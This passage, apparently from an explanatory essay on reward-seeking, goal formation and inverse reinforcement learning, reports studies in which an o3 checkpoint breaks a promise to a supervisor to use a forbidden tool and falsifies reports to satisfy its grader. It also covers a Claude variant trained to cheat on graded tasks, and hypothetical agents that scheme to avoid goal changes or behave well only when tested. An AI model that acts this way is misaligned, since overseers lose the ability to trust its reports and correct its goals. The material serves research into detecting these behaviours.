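|---|---|---|
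| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

In the terms of the lever example, cooperating lowers the current step's reward by c = 1/2 and raises the next step's by b = 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which should make each step its own episode and lead the agent to defect. The agent couldn't observe its previous choice, and its policy was a single number that determined its probability of defecting.

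Agents trained by REINFORCE alone almost always learned to defect. When the team added *population-based training* with large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. This method trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Cooperation was more common when the replacements were more frequent.

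One reason is that the replacements can reward behaviour over a longer period than a single step. But agents sometimes cooperated even when the replacements happened after every step and depended only on the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too. A steady cooperator's latest reward is 0 and a steady defector's is −1/2, so selection on the latest reward favours the cooperator. The team also replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE process, which adjusted the agents according to their total reward over one or more steps. The agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the total covered more than one step.

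Cooperation also appeared without any second process. The team tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, again with a discount factor of zero. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. To see how this can happen, let w be the share of steps on which the agent's previous choice was the same as its current one. If w is the same for both actions, the estimates come to

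Q(defect) = w(−1/2) + (1 − w)(1/2) = 1/2 − w

Q(cooperate) = w(0) + (1 − w)(−1) = w − 1

If previous choices were random, w would be 1/2 and defecting would look better, with an estimate of 0 against −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent that tends to repeat itself has a higher w, and at w = 3/4 both estimates are −1/4. The mistake depends on the agent not knowing what it did before. If it could keep separate estimates for the two rows of the table, defecting would be better by 1/2 in each. So a mouse that can see the cheese is closer has less reason to credit its latest pull of the lever.

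Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that a different agent benefits from each investment. It lowered cooperation to near the level seen without population-based training, although small populations with very frequent replacements still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, whose recommendations changed what users liked and who kept using the service. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also sped up the changes in users' interests and in the mix of users.

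The agents in the prisoner's dilemma didn't plan, and a policy that is a single number can't contain a goal in the stricter sense. The experiment shows that some training methods reward investment in later episodes even when their designers intend otherwise, but not that an agent would come to care about those episodes. Experimenters who find a lever-pulling agent should therefore first check whether the training method was rewarding it for pulling.

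### Gold coins in ten minutes or over all time

Training that doesn't reward long-term goals may still produce them. Carlsmith imagines an agent trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn the goal "maximise gold coins over the next ten minutes" or the goal "maximise gold coins over all time". If the agent never has a chance to give up coins now for more later, it earns the same reward with either goal.

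In the first of two routes Carlsmith describes to a beyond-episode goal, the goal arises for reasons unrelated to gaming the training process. The coin collector learns to value coins obtained at any time because this works well enough. Later it discovers that it is in training, and that it can collect more coins in the long run if it performs well now and avoids having its goal changed. In another version, the agent already understands its training when it develops an open-ended curiosity about the universe.

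On the second route, training creates a long-term goal because having that goal leads the agent to game the training process. Suppose an agent wants to satisfy its curiosity in the short term, and this sometimes lowers its reward. Gradient descent could weaken the curiosity, but it could also make the agent care about satisfying it far into the future. The agent would then have a reason to earn full reward now so that it can satisfy its curiosity after training.

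The argument for the first route is that goals don't come with a time limit by default. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that learns to solve maths problems in five minutes. "Solve this problem" contains no deadline, so the agent may still favour a solution that arrives later. A deadline seems to require an extra component, which would make the goal longer to describe, so the compression and volume arguments would favour the goal without one.

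An agent may also measure time in different units from those that define its episodes, such as moves in a simulation or words in a conversation. After training, these units may correspond to very different lengths of time. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a limit that works for one unit may not work for another.

However, a goal can be short-term in practice without including a deadline. An agent that values honest answers may care only whether its current answer is honest, and not about what follows from it. The claim about simplicity also doesn't favour every long period over every short one. Carlsmith doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month", although he thinks training on longer episodes makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. An agent trained on month-long tasks will have more practice thinking about distant consequences,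 and a long-term goal could build on this.

A built-in planner further weakens the simplicity argument. Its designers have already chosen a discount factor and a point where the search stops adding up rewards, so the learned parts don't need to store a deadline. A learned reward for cheese takes up the same space however far ahead the search looks. The argument applies better to a network that has learned to plan, because such a network also has to learn its time horizon.

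Another objection is that training penalises long-term goals when they make an agent give up reward in the current episode. If the maths agent spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges future generations to solve the problem, it earns nothing and training discourages the behaviour. The strength of this effect depends on how often such choices come up. If only 1% of the mouse's training mazes have a lever, a mouse that pulls every lever gives up an average of 0.001 of the current episode's reward. If training leaves shortfalls of up to 0.02 uncorrected, it could leave the mouse's goal unchanged, just as it can leave a corner-seeking mouse unchanged when the cheese is rarely elsewhere.

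Carlsmith suggests that designers could offer such trade-offs and train the agent against choosing later rewards. This should work best before the agent understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, an agent that wants coins over all time may turn down later rewards so that training doesn't change its goal. It would then behave exactly like an agent that cares only about the current episode.

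Gradient descent also makes the second route difficult, because it works by small changes, each of which has to improve the reward. A mouse that cares about two mazes instead of one has no extra reason to please its trainers if they are likely to change its goal before the second maze. Carlsmith compares this route to turning someone who mostly wants to see his family this week into someone who cares about the distant future, by making tiny adjustments to the connections in his brain. He doesn't rule it out, because it is hard to have reliable intuitions about which changes are possible in a network with so many weights.

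### Reward as a goal shared across environments

An agent's goal can be undesirable even if it doesn't reach beyond the episode. A reward-seeker pursues reward in the current episode, and this could be a single simple goal even if the agent trains in thousands of environments. Such an agent would look for checkmate in chess, cheese in the maze and code that passes the tests in a programming task. It must be able to work out what earns reward in each environment, but it doesn't need to store a separate goal for each.

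Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seekers in a larger family of agents that pursue whatever will make training keep and strengthen their behaviour. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* pursues the reward for the whole episode, while a *return-on-the-action seeker* pursues only the return that training uses to reinforce its current action. The two behave identically if the only reward is undiscounted and comes at the end of the episode, as is usual when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. A *deployment influence seeker* tries to be the agent that developers choose to use, even if this means giving up reward.

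These goals should lead to different behaviour in what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*. Developers truthfully offer an agent control of its own training process inside an isolated system and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-on-the-episode seeker that believes the offer should accept, even though the developers will then probably decide not to use the agent, while an influence seeker should refuse for that reason. Developers who keep retraining agents until none of them accepts may therefore select for influence seekers, or for reward-seekers that no longer believe such offers.

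Redwood Research contrasts these agents with *schemers*, which behave well in training as a means to some later goal. Both have one goal that applies everywhere, but a schemer also has to work out that pleasing its trainers serves that goal. If pleasing them always does, the extra reasoning may fade during training, leaving an agent that simply tries to please its trainers. Redwood Research also allows for a third kind of agent, a patchwork of motives that together earn a high reward, which is close to the heuristics hypothesis. All three could earn nearly the same reward, and then the reward wouldn't determine which one training produces. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* compares the process to Bayesian updating, where the outcome depends on how likely each motive was to begin with and how strongly training selects for it.

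"Seek whatever earns reward" is a simple goal only for an agent that already has a concept of reward. A mouse that has seen only mazes would have to develop a concept of scoring, which may be much harder than recognising cheese. A language model has been trained on text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so the simple-goal and salience hypotheses may both predict that it will seek reward.

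### How a reward-seeking trait could spread

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They want to use these measurements to help test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and check the framework on several models and training set-ups.

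The Price equation from evolutionary biology illustrates the basic idea of such an analysis. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this equation to follow traits in language models that the reward doesn't target. Suppose a share p of a model's responses have some trait, such as reasoning about the grader, and that each round of training makes responses more common in proportion to their reward. The share then changes by

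Δp = Cov(R, z)/R̄ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)/R̄

Here z is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the others, R₁ and R₀ are the average rewards of the two groups, and R̄ is the overall average. If 1% of responses have the trait and earn 0.6 on average, while the rest earn 0.5, the share with the trait rises to about 1.2% after one round. It reaches half after about 25 rounds and 99% after about 50.

The formula depends only on whether the trait correlates with reward, so a useless trait will spread if it tends to occur in responses that earn more reward for some other reason. This agrees with Turner's point that training selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward, but it also shows why reward-seeking would spread if it earned even slightly more than the alternatives.

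The variety of the training environments may also matter, because a habit that works in only one environment has fewer chances to be reinforced when there are many. Using a toy model, the blog post *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough. A rough count with invented figures gives the same result. Suppose training consists of 100,000 episodes divided equally between N environments. In each environment, a local habit appears in half of the episodes, so it has 50,000/N chances to be reinforced. Reward-seeking reasoning appears in only 1% of episodes but works in every environment, so it has 1,000 chances. With 10 environments, each habit has 5,000 chances, five times as many as reward-seeking. With 50 environments, each habit has the same number as reward-seeking, and with 1,000 it has only 50. If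 reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many environments for the numbers to be equal.

The count assumes that success in one environment strengthens reward-seeking in all of them. If the agent learns "think about the grader" separately for chess and for programming, reward-seeking is split up like the habits and loses its advantage. A commenter on *Physics of RL* makes this point and adds that some motives may spread because agents can improve at them quickly. An agent that reasons about reward might discover good strategies sooner than one that doesn't, even if its reasoning is poor at first.

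### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Changing what earns the reward, as in the example of the mouse and the bell, can help show whether an agent is a reward-seeker. Watching it do well at its task can't show this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on language models. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training, and measured whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

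The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described a fictional preference, and trained the model further on them. In one version, the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred the opposite. A second copy of the model learned from documents with these preferences swapped. The documents never described how an AI system behaved, so the model had no such description to imitate.

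The conflict between the two preferences is essential. In early trials with only one preference at a time, a model that learned what the grader liked sometimes inferred that users would like it too. It could then change its behaviour in order to please users. Højmark and colleagues avoid this by comparing the two copies:

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

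R is the share of responses with feature f, such as single quotation marks, and logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means the model tends to side with the grader. The same comparison works with other authorities in place of users, including OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law.

They first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had leaned the same way, so the extra training may not have been strong enough to change this.

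The main experiment used four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from a version of OpenAI's o3 that had reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often on average, though the increase was clear on some sets and small or uncertain on others. Their choices between other authorities changed much less.

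The team then tested a choice that matters more than programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The first two columns of figures show how often each copy broke its promise, and the last shows Δ, calculated from those two rates.

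| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected these models' behaviour, and that the effect grew during this training run. It doesn't show that reward was their final goal because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, an agent that pleases the grader to protect some other goal would behave the same way. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain kind of task, because a model might reason about graders when programming but not when chatting.

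*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 study with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the same effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the tendency can also be limited to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but in ordinary conversations it refused harmful requests as reliably as the normal model. It complied with such requests when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. The most natural explanation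 is that the model kept its earlier values and learned an additional motive that depends on signs of grading. A defender of the simple-goal hypothesis could reply that the model always seeks reward and had no idea how to get it in ordinary conversations, but that would not explain why it behaved well there.

### Reasoning in text and planning

These language models have no built-in tree search, but many write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes amounts to planning. In one case that Højmark and colleagues describe, the late o3 checkpoint considered admitting that it couldn't finish the task honestly. It predicted that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, so it decided to make the promise and break it. This resembles a search with two branches, each scored by its predicted reward.

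In MuZero, however, we know which outputs score the branches, and the search always uses them. A language model uses the same network to propose options, predict their consequences and evaluate them, and nothing forces its action to follow from what it has written. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the written reasoning of the two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of cases, but the checkpoints acted to satisfy a grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any stated reasoning about graders. Written reasoning is therefore more like a partial record of a learned planner than a built-in planner we can inspect.

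Researchers can get better evidence by intervening, as they did with the Sokoban network. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs and found that its actions changed accordingly. They also cite Anthropic's research on Claude Fable 5, where suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Both results link information about the grader to the model's choice of action, but neither identifies a separate component that evaluates outcomes.

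## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a goal

Højmark and colleagues knew which motives they wanted to compare, so they could set up situations in which graders and users wanted opposite things. An observer without a shortlist of goals has to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour, and how well this works depends on what the observer can assume about the agent's planning. If the agent plans perfectly, a few well-chosen environments reveal almost everything about its goal. Every goal remains possible if the observer can assume nothing about the planning, even with a complete record of the agent's behaviour in every environment. An agent with a built-in planner falls between these extremes because its designers know how it searches but not what its networks have learned.

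### Rewards that explain an optimal policy

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses an agent's behaviour to try to infer the reward function the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They identified the large size of this set as the main difficulty.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as follows. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R if and only if, for every action a,

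(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, P_a is a table of the probabilities that action a leads from each state to each other state, P_π is the same table for the actions that the policy chooses, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of state values V under the policy, because those values satisfy V = R + γP_πV. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action.

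Suppose a mouse lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step can either stay where it is or cross to the other room. It always crosses from A to B and then stays in B for ever. The values of the rooms are

V(A) = R(A) + γV(B)  and  V(B) = R(B) + γV(B)

In both rooms, the condition comes down to V(B) ≥ V(A). Subtracting one equation from the other turns this into

R(B) ≥ R(A)

The mouse's behaviour shows only that room B is worth at least as much to it as room A. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B would explain it, but so would 0 and 100, or −3 and −2. Rewards of 0 for both rooms also fit, because a mouse that gains nothing either way has no reason to behave differently. A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy in every environment, so no experiment can rule it out.

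### Which ambiguities more environments remove

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity comes mostly from the choice of units for reward. An agent whose rewards for four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like one whose rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They remove this ambiguity by rescaling every reward function so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has a reward of 1. For the mouse with two rooms, this leaves only one reward function besides the constant one.

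They include constant rewards in the same category and exclude them by assumption. An indifferent agent may happen to act just like an agent that has a goal, so a method guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would misjudge some agents that have goals.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the agent keeps receiving it forever, so it needs care in tasks that an agent can finish early. If the maze ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, an extra reward of 1 per step gives the mouse a reason to stay away from the cheese.

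*Experimental* ambiguity arises because one environment may not offer the choices that would distinguish one goal from another. Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest route to the cheese. It might care only about cheese, or it might also like crackers, but less. If there is always a short route to the cheese, the mouse behaves the same way in either case. An experimenter could add walls that make the route to the cheese longer, to see whether the mouse then goes for crackers. In an example by Amin and Singh, the agent switches to the less valuable place when that place is at most four steps away and the better one is at least eleven steps away.

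A switch like this also lets us estimate how much the agent values each place. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the mouse can get only one of the two foods. If it chooses a cracker four steps away over cheese eleven steps away, the cracker is worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, times as much as the cheese. If it chooses the cheese when the cheese is ten steps away, the cracker is worth at most 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, times as much.

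Amin and Singh show that a two-stage method can find the reward for every state using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. This result assumes that the experimenter can make any action lead to any state and can see what the agent would do in every state.

1. *Find the best and worst states.* The experimenter arranges the states in pairs. In each state, one action lets the agent stay and the other takes it to its partner. The agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst.
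2. *Measure everything else against them.* In each remaining state, the agent can either stay or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst. If it accepts a 50% chance of the best, the state is worth at most 0.5. The experimenter then offers a 25% chance. If the agent stays, the state is worth at least 0.25, and the next offer is 37.5%. Each environment halves the remaining uncertainty for all the states at once.

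With 64 states, it takes 19 environments: six to find the best state, six to find the worst, and seven to measure all the others to within 0.01. With 4,096 states, it takes only 31.

Real experimenters have less freedom, since they can build walls in a maze but can't make a step in one corner lead to the opposite corner. Amin and Singh tested this more realistic case on a 10 × 10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate they could get from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square. They also proved that an experimenter who always picks the most informative maze available can learn nearly as much as one following the best possible strategy, with only a logarithmic factor more mazes.

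Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose each new maze to be one where a policy based on the current estimate of the expert's reward would do as badly as possible. In one demonstration, an expert went to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. A single maze could reveal only the nearest goal, but after three chosen mazes the method had found all three goals and most of the lava.

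### Assumptions that a trained network breaks

These results give some hope of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour, but they depend on at least three assumptions that trained networks often violate.

The agent must act optimally, or the method will treat its mistakes as preferences. Suppose the mouse with two rooms settles in B when the walls are brick and in A when they are wooden. Its choice in the brick building implies R(B) ≥ R(A), and its choice in the wooden one implies R(A) ≥ R(B), so the two rewards must be equal. The method would imply that the mouse is indifferent, although strong habits may reliably guide it in each building.

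Many methods allow for mistakes by assuming that an agent is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones at random. Brown and Young's preference scores use such a rule. The rule works well if the mistakes are random, but the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied tends to steer its mouse towards cheese that is close in a straight line, even if the cheese is behind a wall. An observer who expected only random mistakes might conclude that the mouse likes cheese more when the straight-line distance is short.

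The experimenter must also be able to change how the environment works. Even if a simulator let the mouse gamble between squares, its network would not have been trained on such choices. Levels that distinguish between goals are also often unlike the training levels, because goals that often called for different actions in training would already have earned different rewards. The network may therefore be least likely to act optimally in the most informative environments.

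Finally, the agent must have the same goal in every environment, because the method combines what it learns from all of them. The simple-goal and heuristics hypotheses differ on whether the agent has such a goal, so an observer can't assume one in order to show that it exists. However, if only a constant reward function fitted a mouse's choices across many mazes, the observer could conclude that the mouse was making mistakes or changing its goal.

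False beliefs can also mislead an observer about an agent's goal. In Levine (2026), *Math for AI safety*, a delivery drone with a friendly goal has a map that mislabels a motorway as its destination, so it sets down a pizza in traffic. An observer who couldn't see the map might think the drone wanted to obstruct the road. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on how well an observer with only a record of an agent's behaviour could predict what it would do in a new environment. They assume that the agent is guided by a model of the world.

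A more general limit applies to agents that can recognise tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that, under explicit assumptions, passing a finite set of behavioural tests can't show whether an agent always behaves well or does so only when tested.

### One policy, many planners and goals

If an observer drops the assumption that the agent plans well, the problem becomes much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair (p, R). R is its reward function, and p is its *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if

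p(R) = π

Any reward function R is compatible with the agent's policy π if it is paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it means that observing behaviour can't rule out any goal unless the observer assumes something about how the agent plans.

If we saw a mouse take the shortest route to the cheese in every possible maze, at least three explanations would fit its behaviour.

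| Mouse | Goal | How it chooses | What it would do with the same goal and a perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Get cheese | Takes the best action for its goal | Go to the cheese |
| Anti-rational | Avoid cheese | Takes the worst action for its goal | Keep away from the cheese |
| Indifferent | None | Follows a fixed policy | Anything, since all routes are equally good |

The anti-rational mouse comes from a general construction. For any planner p, define a planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

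−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so reversing both the planner and the goal leaves the behaviour unchanged. This holds in every environment, which is why more mazes can't help here as they did for Amin and Singh.

The first two mice perform the same calculation, since choosing the highest number is equivalent to choosing the lowest after changing all the signs. They could be described as the same mouse, but the two descriptions have different consequences for anyone who wants to change the agent or act on its behalf. If the mouse is anti-rational, an engineer who corrected its planning would produce a mouse that avoids cheese, and a person who wanted to please it would take the cheese away. Armstrong and Mindermann note that, without any assumption about the planner, someone who tries to serve an agent's goal always risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

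The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. An anti-rational mouse seems contrived, and we might hope that it takes longer to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (shortest-program length) and argue in three steps:

1. Any compatible pair gives a description of the policy, because anyone who has p and R can apply one to the other. The shortest description of the policy is therefore hardly longer than that of the shortest compatible pair.
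2. A short instruction turns a description of the policy into a description of the indifferent agent: "have no goal and follow this policy".
3. The indifferent agent is therefore among the simplest explanations, whatever the policy is.

The same steps apply to an agent that values each action for its own sake and looks only one move ahead. The anti-rational agent takes at most a few more bits to specify than the rational one, and in some programming languages it takes no more. Many engineers already write programs that minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward.

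In the earlier example, a search routine took 2,000 bits and a goal took 50, so describing the cheese-seeking planner takes about 2,050 bits. Describing the anti-rational mouse takes perhaps two more, for the two changes of sign. The indifferent mouse takes about the same, because the shortest way to write down its policy may be "choose the move a search for cheese would return". A difference of a few bits means little, since switching to another programming language could easily reverse it.

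Armstrong and Mindermann go further for humans, conjecturing that the explanation most of us would accept is considerably more complex than these odd alternatives because it would have to specify all of our biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a description of someone's "real" preferences would have to include many judgements that their behaviour doesn't settle. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for their conjecture but don't prove it, and the argument is weaker for artificial agents. A mouse that plans almost perfectly has few biases to describe, so the sensible explanation may be about as short as the others, but an observer still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

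All of this is consistent with the argument that training favours compact goals. Training may well have put a 2,050-bit planner with a cheese goal into the network. But an observer who knows only the policy, and that it has a short description, can't conclude that the network contains such a planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann think observers need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as roughly rational planning or which goals are likely. People seem to share many of these, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong.

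### What a known search rule settles

An agent with a built-in planner seems to avoid the problem, because its designers know p. MuZero's search compares outcomes and favours actions with high predicted returns, so the sign of the reward is no longer in doubt.

In the best case, this removes the new ambiguity completely. Suppose the search has a perfect simulator, examines every route to the end of the episode and scores each one with a learned reward predictor. The agent is then optimal for its own predicted reward by design, so an experimenter faces only the milder ambiguity that Amin and Singh showed how to reduce. The predictor's scores could still change with the surroundings, so the experimenter still has to assume that the agent has the same goal in every environment.

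MuZero is further from this ideal. Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" to mean everything that turns a goal into actions, which in MuZero includes the learned prior and the learned model as well as the search. The learned parts can make each of the odd explanations possible again.

**The policy prior can also produce the indifferent mouse.** If the prior is so one-sided in every state that the search never examines other moves, the mouse follows a fixed policy regardless of its reward predictor. A high score for cheese in the predictor would then have no influence on the mouse's route, though we might mistake it for the explanation.

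**The dynamics network can make the anti-rational mouse possible again.** Suppose there is cheese in the left arm of a maze and nothing in the right. One mouse's network predicts that going left leads to the hidden state for cheese, with a reward of 1. Another mouse's network predicts that going left leads to the hidden state for an empty arm and going right to the one for cheese. But its reward predictor is also the wrong way round, giving 1 to the empty arm and 0 to cheese. The two errors cancel, so both mice go left.

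MuZero's training wouldn't correct the second network, because it doesn't check what the hidden states represent. One could argue that the network's hidden states have no meaning beyond the rewards they lead to, and that we have labelled them wrongly. If the network also had to predict what the mouse would see after each move, the error would show up in training. An engineer who wants to read a goal from the reward predictor must therefore first establish what its inputs represent.

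**The value predictor makes errors hard to tell from preferences.** It combines what the mouse wants with what it expects to get. A square may have a high value because the mouse likes being there or because it expects to reach cheese from there. If we know how the mouse will move, we can try to separate the two by rearranging the equation for the values:

R(s) = V(s) − γV(next state)

Suppose γ is 0.9, the cheese is worth 1, and the two squares before it have values of 0.81 and 0.9. Both squares then have an implied reward of zero, so only the cheese matters. If the value predictor instead gives the second square a value of 0.95, the implied reward becomes 0.05 for that square and −0.045 for the one before it. The mouse might have slightly overestimated the second square's value, or it might like that square and dislike the one before it. Its choices, and even its predicted values, fit both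 explanations.

Researchers start with less information about learned planners, since nobody knows their search rule in advance. They had to discover the Sokoban network's equivalent of MuZero's search rule by editing activations rather than by watching the network play.

### Scoring goal-directedness

We can ask how well any goal explains an agent's behaviour, instead of asking which goal it has. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

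Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares two predictions of an agent's actions. One assumes that the agent chooses at random. The other assumes that it pursues a certain goal with some level of competence, but is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this second prediction has the form

probability of action a ∝ e^(β × expected utility of a)

where β sets the level of competence. With β = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large β the agent almost always picks the best action. MEG uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

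MEG = max over β of the average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/number of actions)]

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its choice also gives the cheese's side a probability of 80%. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, while random guessing averages ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

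A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they also describe a version that gives negative scores to agents that do worse than chance. The unsigned score is the same whether an agent pursues a goal or systematically avoids it, so it does not resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

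They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid where the agent must get from the top-left corner to the top-right without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made its actions more random. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent remained optimal, but its score for the true goal went down, because more policies did well, which made its success less surprising.

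When the team used the measure to search for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the search found a narrower goal that included only those squares. Similarly, a mouse that likes all cheese but always eats the nearest piece could appear to want only that piece.

One of their theorems concerns goals that an agent pursues as a means to something else. If an agent's decisions can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, the agent will appear at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, an agent that aims to influence next week must also look goal-directed towards tomorrow. Observers can therefore detect that the agent has some goal without waiting a week. But this makes beyond-episode goals harder to identify, because an agent that cares about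 tomorrow for its own sake may look just like one preparing for next week.

MEG also has several limitations that matter for trained agents:

- It depends on which variables the experimenter considers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. If the experimenter leaves out the variable that the agent really cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.
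- It applies to one distribution of situations. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different parts of the environment.
- Calculating it requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, and may take too much computation in large ones.

If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, the goals "cheese" and "corner" get the same score for every policy, so we can't use the measure to choose between them. We also can't use it to distinguish a planner from a set of habits that produces the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing how behaviour changes under interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely correlate with them, and they think methods that examine a network's internals could have advantages.

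### Judging a language model by its own map

A low score can also mean that an agent is incompetent or misinformed rather than aimless. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by combining behavioural tests with an analysis of the agent's internal representations. Their agent, OpenAI's open language model GPT-OSS-20B, received a text version of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes.

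The model chose fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger and more cluttered. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model's performance didn't depend on a fixed direction or corner, unlike that of a mouse that had learned to go to the top left.

Arghal and colleagues also added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71% against 76%).

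The team suggests that the model learned from its training data that keys usually mean progress in games, an explanation close to the salience hypothesis. The result also resembles the attraction to useless keys in agents trained only on games, but this model's attraction was much weaker when there was no door, and it still reached the goal in 99% of those runs. Reaching the goal is clearly the better single description of its behaviour, though not a complete one.

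Arghal and colleagues examined how the model represented the grid by training probes to reconstruct a map from its activations before it began to reason. The best probe identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. Its map placed the model and the goal near their real positions but was imprecise about walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been moving competently toward the wrong place because its internal map misplaced the goal.

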